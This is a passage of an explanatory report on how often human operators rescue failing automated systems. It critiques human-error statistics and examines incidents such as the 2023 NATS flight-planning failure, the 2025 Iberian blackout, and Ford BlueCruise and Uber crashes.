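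Engineers can guard against silent alarm failures by having the alarm system send a regular signal that it is working, and by having a separate device sound when the signal stops. This device needs its own power and software, or one fault could silence both.

Too many alarms can also hide a silent failure. In 2009 a metro train in Washington, D.C., ran into a stopped train that the automatic control system had failed to detect, and nine people died. The driver braked on seeing the train ahead, but there was not enough time to stop. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) cites the NTSB's finding that operators could not have been expected to know a collision was coming, because the system routinely generated so many alarms about failed track circuits.

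### When a report can say that an alarm was "ignored"

"The operator ignored the alarm" is a claim about what the operator perceived and decided, but an alarm log records only that the system generated an alarm. A report also needs evidence that the alarm reached the operator, because it may have sounded in another room, appeared as a text message or been on the 600th line of a list. Drew and colleagues describe a hospital death in 2010 that followed several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. That is plausible, but staff might also have no memory of the alarms because they were too far away to hear them. To tell which explanation is right, an investigator would need to know how loud the alarms were and where each nurse was standing.

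The report should also describe what the alarm meant to the person who received it. Before the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London in 1999, in which 31 people died, a driver acknowledged a warning horn and then passed a red signal. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues explain that the same horn sounded for yellow and red signals, and that the driver had just passed several yellow signals and was cancelling the horn by habit. Cancelling it proved that the driver had heard the horn, but not that the driver knew the signal was red.

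Investigators can usually use the logs to find out how often the same alarm had sounded in the previous month, how many of those alarms were true, how many other alarms were sounding at the time of the incident, and how the operator's colleagues normally responded. If everyone on the site cancelled the alarm within two seconds, investigators have found a common practice rather than one person's lapse, and should ask why managers accepted it. The same comparison is useful for attention alerts in cars, such as those given before a crash in San Antonio.

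Operators can also have a good reason not to respond to an alarm. Controllers in the conflict-alert data often did not need to act because they had already turned the aircraft, and a nurse may have just checked the patient. An incident report should therefore state what else the operator could see and was doing, and how much time was left to intervene when the alarm sounded. If there was too little time for any action to work, the operator's failure to respond did not affect the outcome, even if it was careless.

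## How often people rescue automated systems, and what human-error percentages count

Because successful rescues rarely lead to an investigation, accident reports are a poor guide to how often they happen. Suppose that automation across an industry fails 1,000 times in a year. Operators recover from 950 of the failures, and the other 50 become accidents. Investigators write 50 reports, and every one can truthfully state that the operator did not step in successfully. Someone who reads only the reports might conclude that people are useless as a backup, although they succeeded 95% of the time. The same 50 reports could come from very different industries:

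| Failures | Recoveries | Accidents | Rescue rate | Reports in which the operator did not step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 9,950 | 50 | 99.5% | 100% |

A rescue rate can mislead too, because it is an average over easy and hard failures. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 failures leave plenty of time and 100 leave very little. Operators might recover from 891 of the slow failures (99%) and 59 of the fast ones (59%), leaving 9 accidents from slow failures and 41 from fast ones. If engineers eliminated the slow failures, accidents would fall from 50 to 41, but the rescue rate would drop from 95% to 59%. The operators would seem to have become much worse at their job, even though only the mix of failures had changed.

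The experimenters on Volvo's test track recorded both the 21 drivers who hit the object and the 55 who avoided it. A reader who saw only the crashes might conclude that drivers always hit it. Outside a laboratory, someone has to look for the cases in which people prevented an accident.

### Observing ordinary flights

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), which brought together US regulators, aircraft makers, airlines, pilots' representatives and researchers, did look for them. It studied the systems that control an aircraft's flight path, such as the autopilot and the flight management computer. It used data from 26 accidents, 20 major incidents, 734 voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, and 9,155 ordinary flights around the world. The data on ordinary flights came from Line Operations Safety Audits, in which trained observers accompany crews and record problems,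 errors and how the crew handles them.

Observers noted an aircraft malfunction on 20% of these flights, or roughly 1,800. Investigators had identified malfunctions as a factor in 15% of the accidents (about four of the 26) and in more than half of the major incidents. The group concluded that pilots successfully manage malfunctions as part of normal operations, and that the aviation system depends on them to do so.

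This is good evidence that pilots routinely cope with broken equipment, but the group did not calculate how often pilots rescue a failing automated system. The 20% covers malfunctions of any equipment on the aircraft, and many may have posed little danger. The observers also could not know how many flights would have ended badly if the crew had done nothing.

The audits represent ordinary flying much better than accident reports do, because observers travel on a random sample of an airline's flights. But airlines request the audits, so participating airlines may care more about safety than others, and crews may be more careful with an observer in the cockpit. The sample is also too small to study the most dangerous failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 flights will probably appear once or not at all in 9,155 flights.

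A safe landing doesn't always mean that the crew handled the problem well. The audits included unstabilised approaches, in which the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not settled for landing. The standard advice is to abandon such an approach and go around for another attempt, but crews did this only 3% of the time. Another 87% ended in a normal landing, and 10% in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly late. The success rate is therefore 97% if success means landing safely, but 3% if it means following the advice. Going around was not easy, since 98% of the crews who did so exceeded some limit, such as the maximum speed for the flaps.

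Observers' written accounts can also help explain why some crews do well. The group analysed more than 2,200 accounts of flights on which observers had rated the crew's use of automation as either poor to marginal or outstanding. Crews that followed the standard procedure of announcing and cross-checking each autopilot mode still sometimes became confused. Crews avoided confusion by anticipating what a mode would do next and briefing each other more thoroughly than the procedures required. This would be hard to learn from accidents alone, because there would be no successful crews for comparison.

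The group also named some notable rescues. On a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005, a software fault allowed the flight computers to use readings from a sensor already known to be faulty. The aircraft's documentation gave the crew no specific steps for the upset that followed, so they relied on their own knowledge and skill. In 2009 birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549, and the captain landed it on the Hudson River. The group cited his decision as an example of good judgement, but it also cited the NTSB's finding that the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling had helped. Crediting him alone would therefore be incomplete, as blaming one person for an accident can be.

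Some rescues lead to an official report, as with the ore carrier FMG Nicola. But the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found that investigators of major incidents concentrate on what went wrong and rarely describe in detail what the crew did right.

### Two recoveries at nuclear plants

*Situations Saved by the Human Operator when Automation Failed* (Lackman and Söderlund, 2013), written for the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, describes two nuclear events chosen because operators had made a large difference.

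At Vandellós in Spain, on the evening of 19 October 1989, severe vibration broke a turbine's oil pipes. The oil caught fire, and hydrogen leaking from the damaged generator exploded. The reactor shut down automatically, but it still needed cooling. The fire destroyed electrical cables and melted the compressed-air pipes that drove most of the valves. Seawater flooded the reactor building through a door that someone had left open. The pressure and temperature in the cooling system came close to the limits beyond which the plant could have lost its cooling, and the temperature came within 5 °C of its limit. The control-room staff focused on keeping the two remaining main circulation fans running, while operators adjusted valves by hand. They had restored heat removal by the next day.

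On 25 July 2006, a short circuit outside the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden sent a surge through its backup power systems. The reactor's automatic shutdown began, but two of the four diesel generators failed to supply power automatically. The control room lost some of its instruments, and the operators could not see the position of the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. After 22 minutes they connected the two generators by hand, which restored the instruments and let them confirm that the rods were in place.

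The Forsmark investigators concluded that the core would probably have melted if all four power systems had failed and nobody had intervened within eight hours. In the actual event, two of the four were working. Even if those two had failed, the operators would have had hours to act, much longer than a pilot or driver usually gets.

Equipment mattered in both cases. The operators at Vandellós could improvise because each air-driven valve also had a handwheel. Without the handwheels, equally skilled operators might have failed, and an investigator might have concluded that they did not restore cooling in time. Lackman and Söderlund recommend preserving such manual controls, along with simpler aids like torches and portable fire extinguishers.

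Two events chosen because they ended well can show that rescues happen, but not how often. Lackman and Söderlund heard many stories from experienced staff about people who had stopped an incident early, but found it very difficult to locate written records of these cases. They therefore suggest observing people during normal work, as airlines do.

### The 94% figure for road crashes

Percentages of accidents due to human error leave out the cases where people prevented an accident. One of the best-known figures, that human error causes 94% of car crashes, comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015), a two-page statistical summary by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency.

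From 2005 to 2007, researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene. NHTSA describes the survey elsewhere as a nationally representative sample of crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed away. The researchers normally gave each crash one "critical reason", meaning the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact. This was often the last failure in a chain. Using weights to estimate national totals, NHTSA reported these results:

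| Critical reason assigned to | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Driver | 94% |
| Vehicle | 2% |
| Environment, including the road and weather | 2% |
| Unknown | 2% |

The driver's share included failures to notice something, poor decisions, poor control of the car and falling asleep. NHTSA warned that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash" or as an assignment of fault.

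The warning matters because better road markings or new tyres might have prevented a crash that counts entirely as the driver's. If a driver with worn tyres takes a badly marked bend too fast and leaves the road, the researcher might choose "too fast for the curve" as the critical reason, which puts the crash in the 94%. The survey recorded other factors separately, but they don't affect this percentage. Road design is rarely the last thing to go wrong, so it was the critical reason in only about 1,000 of an estimated 2.2 million crashes, or one in 2,200, though it surely contributed to more.

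The researchers were also more likely to miss faults in the vehicle. They inspected the outside of the cars without examining them in detail, so they mostly found problems with visible parts such as tyres and brakes. NHTSA cautioned that the results might not represent internal faults.

Many people have repeated the 94% figure without the warnings. The headline of Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019), a newspaper column, put drivers "at fault" in 94% of crashes, although the text included NHTSA's definition of a critical reason. A Maine resident submitted NHTSA's summary to the state legislature with testimony that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failures only 2%, and that there was no evidence that vehicle safety inspections make roads safer. The 2% is weak evidence against inspections because the researchers never inspected the vehicles thoroughly.

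The 94% figure also has little to do with fallback operators, because nearly all the drivers in the survey were driving the cars themselves. It doesn't mean that automation would prevent 94% of crashes, either. An automated car could make its own mistakes, and it would still have to cope with the worn tyres and the badly marked bend. The survey didn't count the times drivers avoided a crash, so it can't show whether automation would do better than drivers.

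### The 70 to 80% figure for aviation

The often-repeated claim that human error causes 70 to 80% of aviation accidents can't be interpreted without knowing which accidents it covers and what counts as an error. In *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, Holloway and Johnson mention a similar, often-quoted figure of 75 to 80% for accidents in general, but they do not trace its origin. Their own analysis shows how a number of about this size can arise.

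Holloway, at NASA, and Johnson, at the University of Glasgow, examined 114 full NTSB reports adopted from 1996 to 2004 on accidents in aviation, rail, road, marine and pipeline transport and with hazardous materials. Working independently, they split the board's probable causes and contributing factors into separate items. They assigned each item to one of nine categories, such as human error, maintenance, company, regulation and design, and then combined these into four groups. For the 30 aviation reports, the two analysts got these results:

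| Group | Share of all causes | Share of reports with at least one such cause |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 42–43% | 70–73% |
| Organisations | 44–47% | 63% |
| Equipment | 12–15% | 33–37% |
| Other | 2–3% | 7–10% |

A writer could therefore use the same 30 reports to claim either that individuals account for about 43% of the causes or that individual error played a part in 73% of the accidents. The second claim resembles the popular figure, but organisational causes also played a part in 63% of the accidents. The "individuals" category includes maintenance errors as well as pilots' errors.

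Holloway and Johnson tested the complaint that investigators stop once they have found someone to blame. Across all 114 reports, organisations accounted for about half of the causes and individuals for just under a third. Only 15 or 16 reports, depending on the analyst, named individuals without naming an organisation. This is strong evidence against the complaint for the NTSB's major investigations. The finding may not hold for smaller accidents, because the analysts left out the board's shorter reports.

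Adding probable causes and contributing factors together also hides how investigators ranked them. In the 21 highway accidents that Holloway and Johnson detail, human error made up 43–45% of the probable causes but 17–22% of the contributing factors. Companies and regulators together made up 34–39% of the probable causes and 48–51% of the contributing factors. A reader who looks only at the probable cause will therefore see proportionately more about the driver and less about the driver's employer.

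The two analysts usually agreed on the broad pattern, but individual cases could be hard to classify. One NTSB report gave the probable cause of a crash as a truck driver's "inability to stop" at a sign because the brakes had been badly maintained and inadequately inspected. One analyst counted the inability to stop as human error. The other did not think the board was attributing any error to the driver, and counted only the poor maintenance and inspection.

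Neither method of counting shows whether the operator could have prevented the accident. Both would count an accident under human error whether the pilot had two seconds to respond or twenty minutes, and whether the display was misleading or clear. To find out, an analyst would have to reread each report and compare the time the crew had to intervene with the time they needed.

*People or systems* (Holden, 2009) argues that safety specialists now learn that accidents have many interacting causes, but that safety management in practice still concentrates on people. This is consistent with the NTSB results, because a company can read a report that criticises its procedures and still respond mainly by retraining its staff.

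### Counts of automation accidents

Research on accidents involving automation has similar problems. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review published by the American research organisation MITRE, compiles earlier lists and studies. It does not classify a new set of accidents, so its percentages come from different researchers who counted different things.

One set of percentages comes from the FAA (1996), whose human-factors team included American and European regulators with university advisers. The team studied accident and incident reports, including confidential reports from pilots. Incorrect settings appeared in 28% of the reports, improper use of systems in 15% and lack of mode awareness in 6%. The team suspected that the last figure was low because people struggle to report something they were not aware of. A pilot who never noticed that the autopilot had changed mode would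 probably describe the incident as something else.

The review also shows how different researchers can describe the same crash. It includes a list based mainly on the FAA team's work and another by the aviation researcher Charles Billings, who named the features of the automation that he thought were involved:

| Crash | Description in the list based on the FAA's work | Factor named by Billings |
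|---|---|---|
| Bangalore, 1990 | Inappropriate use of a descent mode | System complexity and autonomy |
| Strasbourg, 1992 | Crew apparently selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.3 degrees | Inadequate feedback |
| Nagoya, 1994 | Crew accidentally activated the mode for abandoning a landing, then struggled against its effects | Complexity and autonomy |

Both descriptions can be true, since poor feedback may be why a crew does not notice a wrong setting. But an analyst who had to put each crash in one category could classify all three as pilot error based on the first list, or as design problems based on the second.

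Gawron also reproduces a 1995 classification by Funk, Lyall and Riley, in which 44% of entries concern the design of automation and 56% its use. These are percentages of citations in sources such as research papers, accident and incident reports and a survey of experts, not of accidents. A problem that many people write about will therefore account for a large share even if it rarely causes an accident.

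The split between design and use depends on how the same citations are grouped. The 56% for use includes 24% under a heading about problems created by poor system design, and 9% under a similar heading for poor interfaces. Counting both as design would make the split 77% for design and 23% for use.

The review's accident list includes several recoveries, but mostly dramatic ones. In 1985 a Boeing 747 near San Francisco lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached the limits of its control, which hid the growing problem much as Bainbridge had described two years earlier. The captain disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft went into a steep dive, and the crew recovered. An analyst could count this as a rescue because the crew saved the aircraft, or as a failed takeover because the dive came after the captain took control.

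### Data that would give a true rescue rate

A useful definition of the rescue rate would leave out failures that would have been harmless anyway:

*rescue rate = failures in which a person prevented harm / failures that would have caused harm if nobody had acted*

In the example of 1,000 failures, suppose that 800 of the 950 recoveries would have happened without any help, perhaps because a second computer took over. That leaves 200 dangerous failures. Operators prevented harm in 150 of them, so the true rescue rate is 75%, not 95%. Analysts would also need to count separately the times a person made a harmless failure dangerous, as the operators did at Three Mile Island.

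To calculate the rate, someone would need a record of every failure, including unreported ones. For each one, they would need to know when the first noticeable sign appeared, what the operator did and when, and what would probably have happened otherwise. Equipment logs can supply most of the times, and engineers could estimate the last item by replaying the failure in a simulator without the operator's action.

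Observers alone could not collect enough cases. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 10,000 flights and crews handle 99% of them, observers would need to watch about a million flights to see 100 such failures, including one the crew did not handle. Automatic recording is the only practical way to cover that many flights.

Airlines probably come closest to having the data. Many already analyse their flight recordings and collect confidential reports from pilots, who can explain what they saw and intended. A US programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing combines such sources from different organisations and removes identifying details. Aircraft manufacturers also receive data on how their equipment performs in service.

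The main obstacle is fear of how others will use the information. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group had trouble getting pilots' confidential reports because lawyers had used some in a civil lawsuit after an accident. Manufacturers told the group that worries about product liability discouraged them from sharing data on weaknesses in their designs. Legal protection for the reports would help, though it might also keep useful evidence from accident victims.

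Car makers could log every automation failure and takeover, but a takeover is not necessarily a rescue. Liang and colleagues' analysis of 1,143 takeovers on real roads shows how quickly people responded, but not how many would otherwise have crashed. Owners of power stations and chemical plants have logs of alarms and operators' actions, and cloud companies keep records of software incidents that engineers had to repair. In each industry, a regulator or an independent research body could request records of all failures above a set level of danger, including those that ended well, and publish separate rescue rates for short and long intervention windows.

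## What independent investigators found in recent failures

Nobody publishes rescue rates of this kind yet, but a good investigation report often includes enough event times to work out the intervention window for a single failure. In the recent cases below, the windows ranged from about five seconds to about four hours, and even the engineers who had four hours did not restore their system in time.

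### The UK flight-planning failure of 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that processes flight plans for UK airspace stopped working. NATS, the company that runs most of the country's air traffic control, had used this version of the system since 2018. The Stack, drawing on NATS's own investigation, reports that this version had processed more than 15 million flight plans.

The flight plan that stopped the UK air traffic software was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, according to Aviation News Online. Two waypoints on the route, one in North Dakota and one in northern France, had the same three-letter code. When the software tried to identify the part of the route that crossed UK airspace, it used the wrong one, so the flight appeared to leave the UK before it had arrived. The software was designed to shut down in such cases to avoid passing corrupt data to air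 traffic controllers. The backup computer could take over if the first one broke, but it ran the same software, so it also shut down when it tried to process the plan.

NATS held about four hours of flight data that the system had already processed, so controllers could carry on for that long. The engineers had the same four hours to prevent most of the disruption, but they took about six hours.

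The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) examined how engineers responded. A junior engineer at the control centre began checks immediately. According to Newswav's account of the review, 34 minutes passed before anyone contacted a more senior engineer, who was working remotely. This engineer's login details "could not be readily verified due to the architecture of the system". After exhausting the remote options, the engineer travelled to the site, which took about an hour and a half. NATS did not ask the software's supplier for help until more than four hours had passed, and by then the stored data had run out. The supplier then found the cause fairly quickly.

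The engineers noticed the failure at once, so nearly all the delay was in diagnosing it. The 34-minute wait and the journey alone took just over half of the window. Bainbridge's argument about practice also applies, because the system had handled millions of plans without this fault and the engineers had had no chance to learn what it looks like.

Newswav blamed an engineer's password problem in its headline. The reviewers traced that problem to the system's architecture, which the engineer could not have changed that morning. According to Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process*, they made 34 recommendations, including calling in suppliers much sooner and reviewing the technical documentation. If NATS had responded only by telling its engineers to take more care with passwords, the next unfamiliar fault could have taken just as long to fix.

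The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. The harm was limited to delays and cancellations because the software shut down before it could give controllers misleading information. An automatic shutdown can therefore be the safe response but still leave people with a difficult repair.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 Spanish time on 28 April 2025, after the voltage on the grid rose too high. Power stations disconnect automatically when this happens, to protect their equipment. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and connected equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power and push the voltage up. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb it and bring the voltage down. If a power station that is absorbing reactive power disconnects,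 the voltage rises further and may cause others to disconnect.

According to published timelines, less than 90 seconds passed between the start of the last voltage rise and the collapse, and most of the disconnections came in the last half-minute. Operators in Spain switched some of the voltage-control equipment by hand, so they would have had to notice the rise, decide it was dangerous, and choose and connect the right equipment, all within those 90 seconds. A control-room crew could hardly be expected to do this reliably, especially since a rise in voltage doesn't show that power stations are about to disconnect.

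In the preceding half-hour, power and voltage had twice swung back and forth across the grid, which engineers call oscillation. The operators reduced exports to France and connected more lines. These steps calmed the oscillations but also tended to raise the voltage. Counting from the first oscillation, the operators had about half an hour to step in, but they used it to solve a different problem. An investigator who knows what came next could easily say that they should have kept more margin against high voltage, but that judgment risks hindsight bias.

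In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its *Expert Panel Final Report* on the blackout of 28 April 2025. The panel had 49 members from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. Experts from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout chaired it. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the findings, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and differences in how voltage was regulated. The panel did not single out an operator's decision as the main cause.

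WattClarity's *The ENTSO-E ‘Factual Report’ on ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* quotes an earlier factual report from the same panel as saying that it was not meant to allocate liability or responsibility. The companies, however, have blamed each other. In June 2025 Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, said that conventional power stations had failed to control voltage as the rules required. The utilities' trade association replied that Red Eléctrica was responsible for voltage and had not scheduled enough power stations able to control it. Both explanations can be true, and a Spanish government report that month criticised both sides. But they lead to different remedies, paid for by different people, so each side has a reason to emphasise the other's part. A list of interacting factors is probably the most accurate description of the blackout, but it lets each company quote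 the factors that suit it.

Digital Substation reports that the panel could not fully reconstruct the oscillations because the grid had too few phasor measurement units, which take precisely timed readings many times a second. The 21 recommendations therefore include better measurement and automatic detection of oscillations. They also include regular tests of restarting power stations after a blackout. Automatic detection would give operators an earlier warning, but only faster automatic voltage control would help in the last 90 seconds.

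### The Ford BlueCruise crashes of 2024

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. The crashes happened in San Antonio and Philadelphia in February and March 2024 and killed three people. BlueCruise is Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on selected highways but requires them to keep watching the road. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision.

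In San Antonio, a Honda had stopped in the middle lane of a lit, straight highway at night. The Ford's driver had a clear line of sight for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at 74.7 mph. Another driver ahead of the Ford had changed lanes in time to avoid the Honda. The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver had adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

Twelve seconds is several times the average takeover time in experiments, but it is the most time the driver could have had to react. A driver first has to recognise that the lights ahead belong to a stopped car, and the NTSB thought the main clue was that the Honda appeared to grow as the Ford approached. At a steady speed, an object 12 seconds away takes six seconds to double in apparent size and another three to double again, so much of the evidence that the Honda had stopped came late.

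BlueCruise uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. It gave the driver a sound and a visual alert 29 seconds before the impact and again at 8 seconds. Each meant that he had been looking away from the road continuously for at least five seconds, and possibly eight. In the last five seconds, the camera system recorded these glances:

| Where the driver looked, in order | Duration |
|---|---|
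| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The glances at the road add up to one second. Another passage in the NTSB's report gives a maximum total of 0.4 seconds, which is probably a mistake, since that is the length of the longest single glance.

The driver watched the road for at most about four of the 12 seconds, and perhaps for only one. The second alert followed at least five seconds of continuous looking away, so he was looking away for about the first four seconds. The published data don't show where he looked for the next three. He looked at the road for only one of the last five.

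During those last five seconds, the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It was designed to alert a driver after five seconds of looking away, but looking at the road for only 0.2 seconds restarted the count. A driver could therefore spend almost the whole journey looking at a map without triggering an alert. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, requires top-rated systems to alert the driver after three seconds, to add up shorter glances, and to reset the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. A three-second limit would have triggered the driver's last alert two to five seconds earlier, at least 10 seconds before the impact.

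The car was also poorly equipped to detect the Honda. Ford had designed the adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was going faster than 65 mph, because false detections could make it brake suddenly for a sign or a bridge. This design relied more heavily on the driver, but the owner's manual did not mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking remained on, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such a system to respond reliably to a stationary car at night and at that speed.

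The NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to distraction "stemming from overreliance on the vehicle's hands-free partial automation system" and disengagement from driving. It listed the automation's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor, along with the Honda's position, which may have been due to its driver being drunk.

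The NTSB's term "overreliance" is weaker evidence about the driver's state of mind than it sounds, because the board defines it as using automation without properly monitoring it, or in situations it was not designed for. By this definition, looking at the screen for too long is overreliance, whatever the reason. The driver told police he was following directions to a charging station, and people also look at maps for too long in ordinary cars. The board's stronger evidence is research it cites, in which drivers using Level 2 systems looked away for longer and did more unrelated tasks than when driving manually. The NTSB also thought this driver understood the system's limitations, but he could not have learned about the 65 mph limit from his manual.

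In Philadelphia, the driver's own conduct played a larger part. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal standard of 0.08. She was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit, and a camera image indicated she was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel. At her speed, the line of sight gave her about five seconds to see a stopped car, compared with 7.9 seconds at the limit. A car ahead may have blocked her view for part of that time before swerving around the obstruction.

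The monitoring was weak here too. When investigators recreated the driver's position in a similar car, the camera system classified looking at the phone as looking through the windshield. Drivers could also use BlueCruise without the function that limits speed. The NTSB included impairment and distraction in the probable cause and listed Ford's poor integration of speed control as a contributing factor. Newsday reported in March 2026 that prosecutors had charged the driver with homicide while driving under the influence and that the case was still pending.

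In a reply carried by KTVZ, Ford emphasised that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's findings if "failure" means a broken part, since the board ruled out the cars' mechanical condition as a factor. But the board also found deficiencies in how Ford had designed the monitoring and combined its safety functions, which would be design-induced failures under van Paassen and colleagues' classification.

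The board addressed all six new recommendations to Ford or the US government. It asked Ford to detect repeated short glances and to keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise. It asked the government to require better driver monitoring and to make cars record data about partial automation. The recorders were also unreliable. One in the San Antonio car saved nothing about the crash, so investigators could not establish whether the collision warning had sounded. Ford learned of that crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum.

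The NTSB found inattention or distraction linked to overreliance in every earlier crash it had investigated with this level of automation. The drivers were in cars from different manufacturers, so the Kemeny commissioners' reasoning about repeated mistakes applies here. The NTSB's recommendations reflect that reasoning better than the first sentence of its probable-cause statements does.

### The Uber death in Tempe

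The NTSB had used a similar ranking for the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018. It gave the probable cause as the test driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It then listed three contributing factors at Uber, which were inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors were the drug-impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

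*“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*, from the European road-safety group ETSC, notes that the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her at 39 mph. The software did not classify her correctly or predict her path, and it warned the driver only in the last fraction of a second, too late to help someone who was not watching the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. That driver may have had less than 5.6 seconds, because the car's sensors could detect a person in the dark before a human could see her.

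Uber had more control over the driver than Ford had over its customers. It hired and trained her, put her alone in the car and had a camera pointed at her. This helps explain why the NTSB named the company so prominently in the Tempe case but named only the vehicle's limitations in the San Antonio case. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) quotes the board's chairman, who described the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by Uber. In its recommendations, the board also looked beyond the driver, telling NHTSA in a letter that tests of automated vehicles on public roads needed safety requirements.

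The criminal case held only the driver responsible. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings, prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The outcome of the case does not reflect Uber's failure to supervise her.

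### A ship that its crew and tugs saved

On 7 February 2025, the engine of the FMG Nicola shut down as the ship was leaving Port Hedland in Western Australia. The ship was 327 metres long and carrying 237,000 tonnes of iron ore. The port's only shipping channel narrows to 162 metres, and the water beside it is much shallower. A stranded ship could have blocked the port, with up to three other large ships already in the channel.

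*Propulsion failure of FMG Nicola, Port Hedland, Western Australia* (2025), an interim report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, describes how a switch that protects the ship's engine from low lubricating oil pressure stopped it while the pressure was normal. The normal pressure is about 250 kilopascals (kPa). If it falls, the monitoring system starts a spare pump at 210 kPa, sounds an alarm at 200 kPa and slows the engine at 180 kPa. The switch is meant to stop the engine at 160 kPa to prevent its destruction. Because the switch was independent of the monitoring system, no low-pressure alarm sounded before the engine stopped, and the display showed a steady reading.

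The engineers had contradictory information. The reading had stayed normal and none of the usual earlier alarms had gone off, which suggested a false shutdown. But restarting an engine that really had no oil pressure could have wrecked it. They identified the faulty switch, confirmed that the other engine systems were normal and restarted the engine about eight minutes after it stopped.

Meanwhile, the harbour pilots centred the rudder, directed the tugs and called for more. About a minute before the failure, one of the three tugs had released its line at its master's request, leaving two attached. The first extra tug arrived at 15:34, about 11 minutes after the engine restarted. The ship left the charted channel and travelled along its edge, but inspectors found no damage. ATSB's final report, *Loss of propulsion of FMG Nicola Port Hedland, Western Australia* (2026), confirmed that the false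 activation caused the failure and found that the response had followed port procedures.

The investigators did not calculate how long people had to intervene. It was probably minutes, because the ship was moving at about eight knots and approached the side of the channel while its engine was stopped. The pilots and engineers also had advantages that Ford's drivers lacked. Several trained people shared the work, and tugs were already beside the ship because the port's rules provided for such an emergency. The case is good evidence that people can act as a backup when they have time, information and equipment, but not that a lone person can do so in a few seconds.

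Although the rescue succeeded, the people responsible for the ship replaced the switch after tests showed that it worked erratically and activated at 185 kPa. They also increased the delay from 0.1 to 1.9 seconds before the switch could stop the engine, and introduced monthly calibration. According to ATSB's *Erroneous switch activation led to bulk carrier engine shutdown in Port Hedland* (2026), the operator also introduced a fleet-wide procedure for responding quickly to this kind of shutdown, and the port authority updated its emergency procedures.

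This rescue nearly went uninvestigated. The ship's master submitted incident reports, but they did not reach the ATSB. Within a week, the ATSB received an anonymous claim about a grounding, but it did not start investigating until July, after media reports prompted further inquiries.

### The Tesla crash in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the car's self-driving software had been on, according to Fortune (2026). The software, which Tesla calls Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is a Level 2 system.

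NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report, supports part of the driver's account. He had engaged the software, but data from the car indicate that he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone when it crashed. If the data are right, the driver took control away from the automation rather than failing to correct it as a fallback operator. Being blamed after using automation does not by itself make him a moral crumple zone.

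The pedal data do not show why the driver pressed the accelerator. He might have done it deliberately, confused it with the brake or had a medical emergency, and each explanation would call for a different remedy. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Covering Katy, a local news site, reports that prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the preliminary report appeared. Tesla had published its own account of the override four days after the crash. The company has an obvious interest in that account. The NTSB reported the same pedal input, which gives the account some support, but the data come from Tesla's car and Tesla is a party to the investigation.

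### The cases compared

The table gives the longest window that the evidence supports. The time a person realistically had to understand the problem was often shorter.

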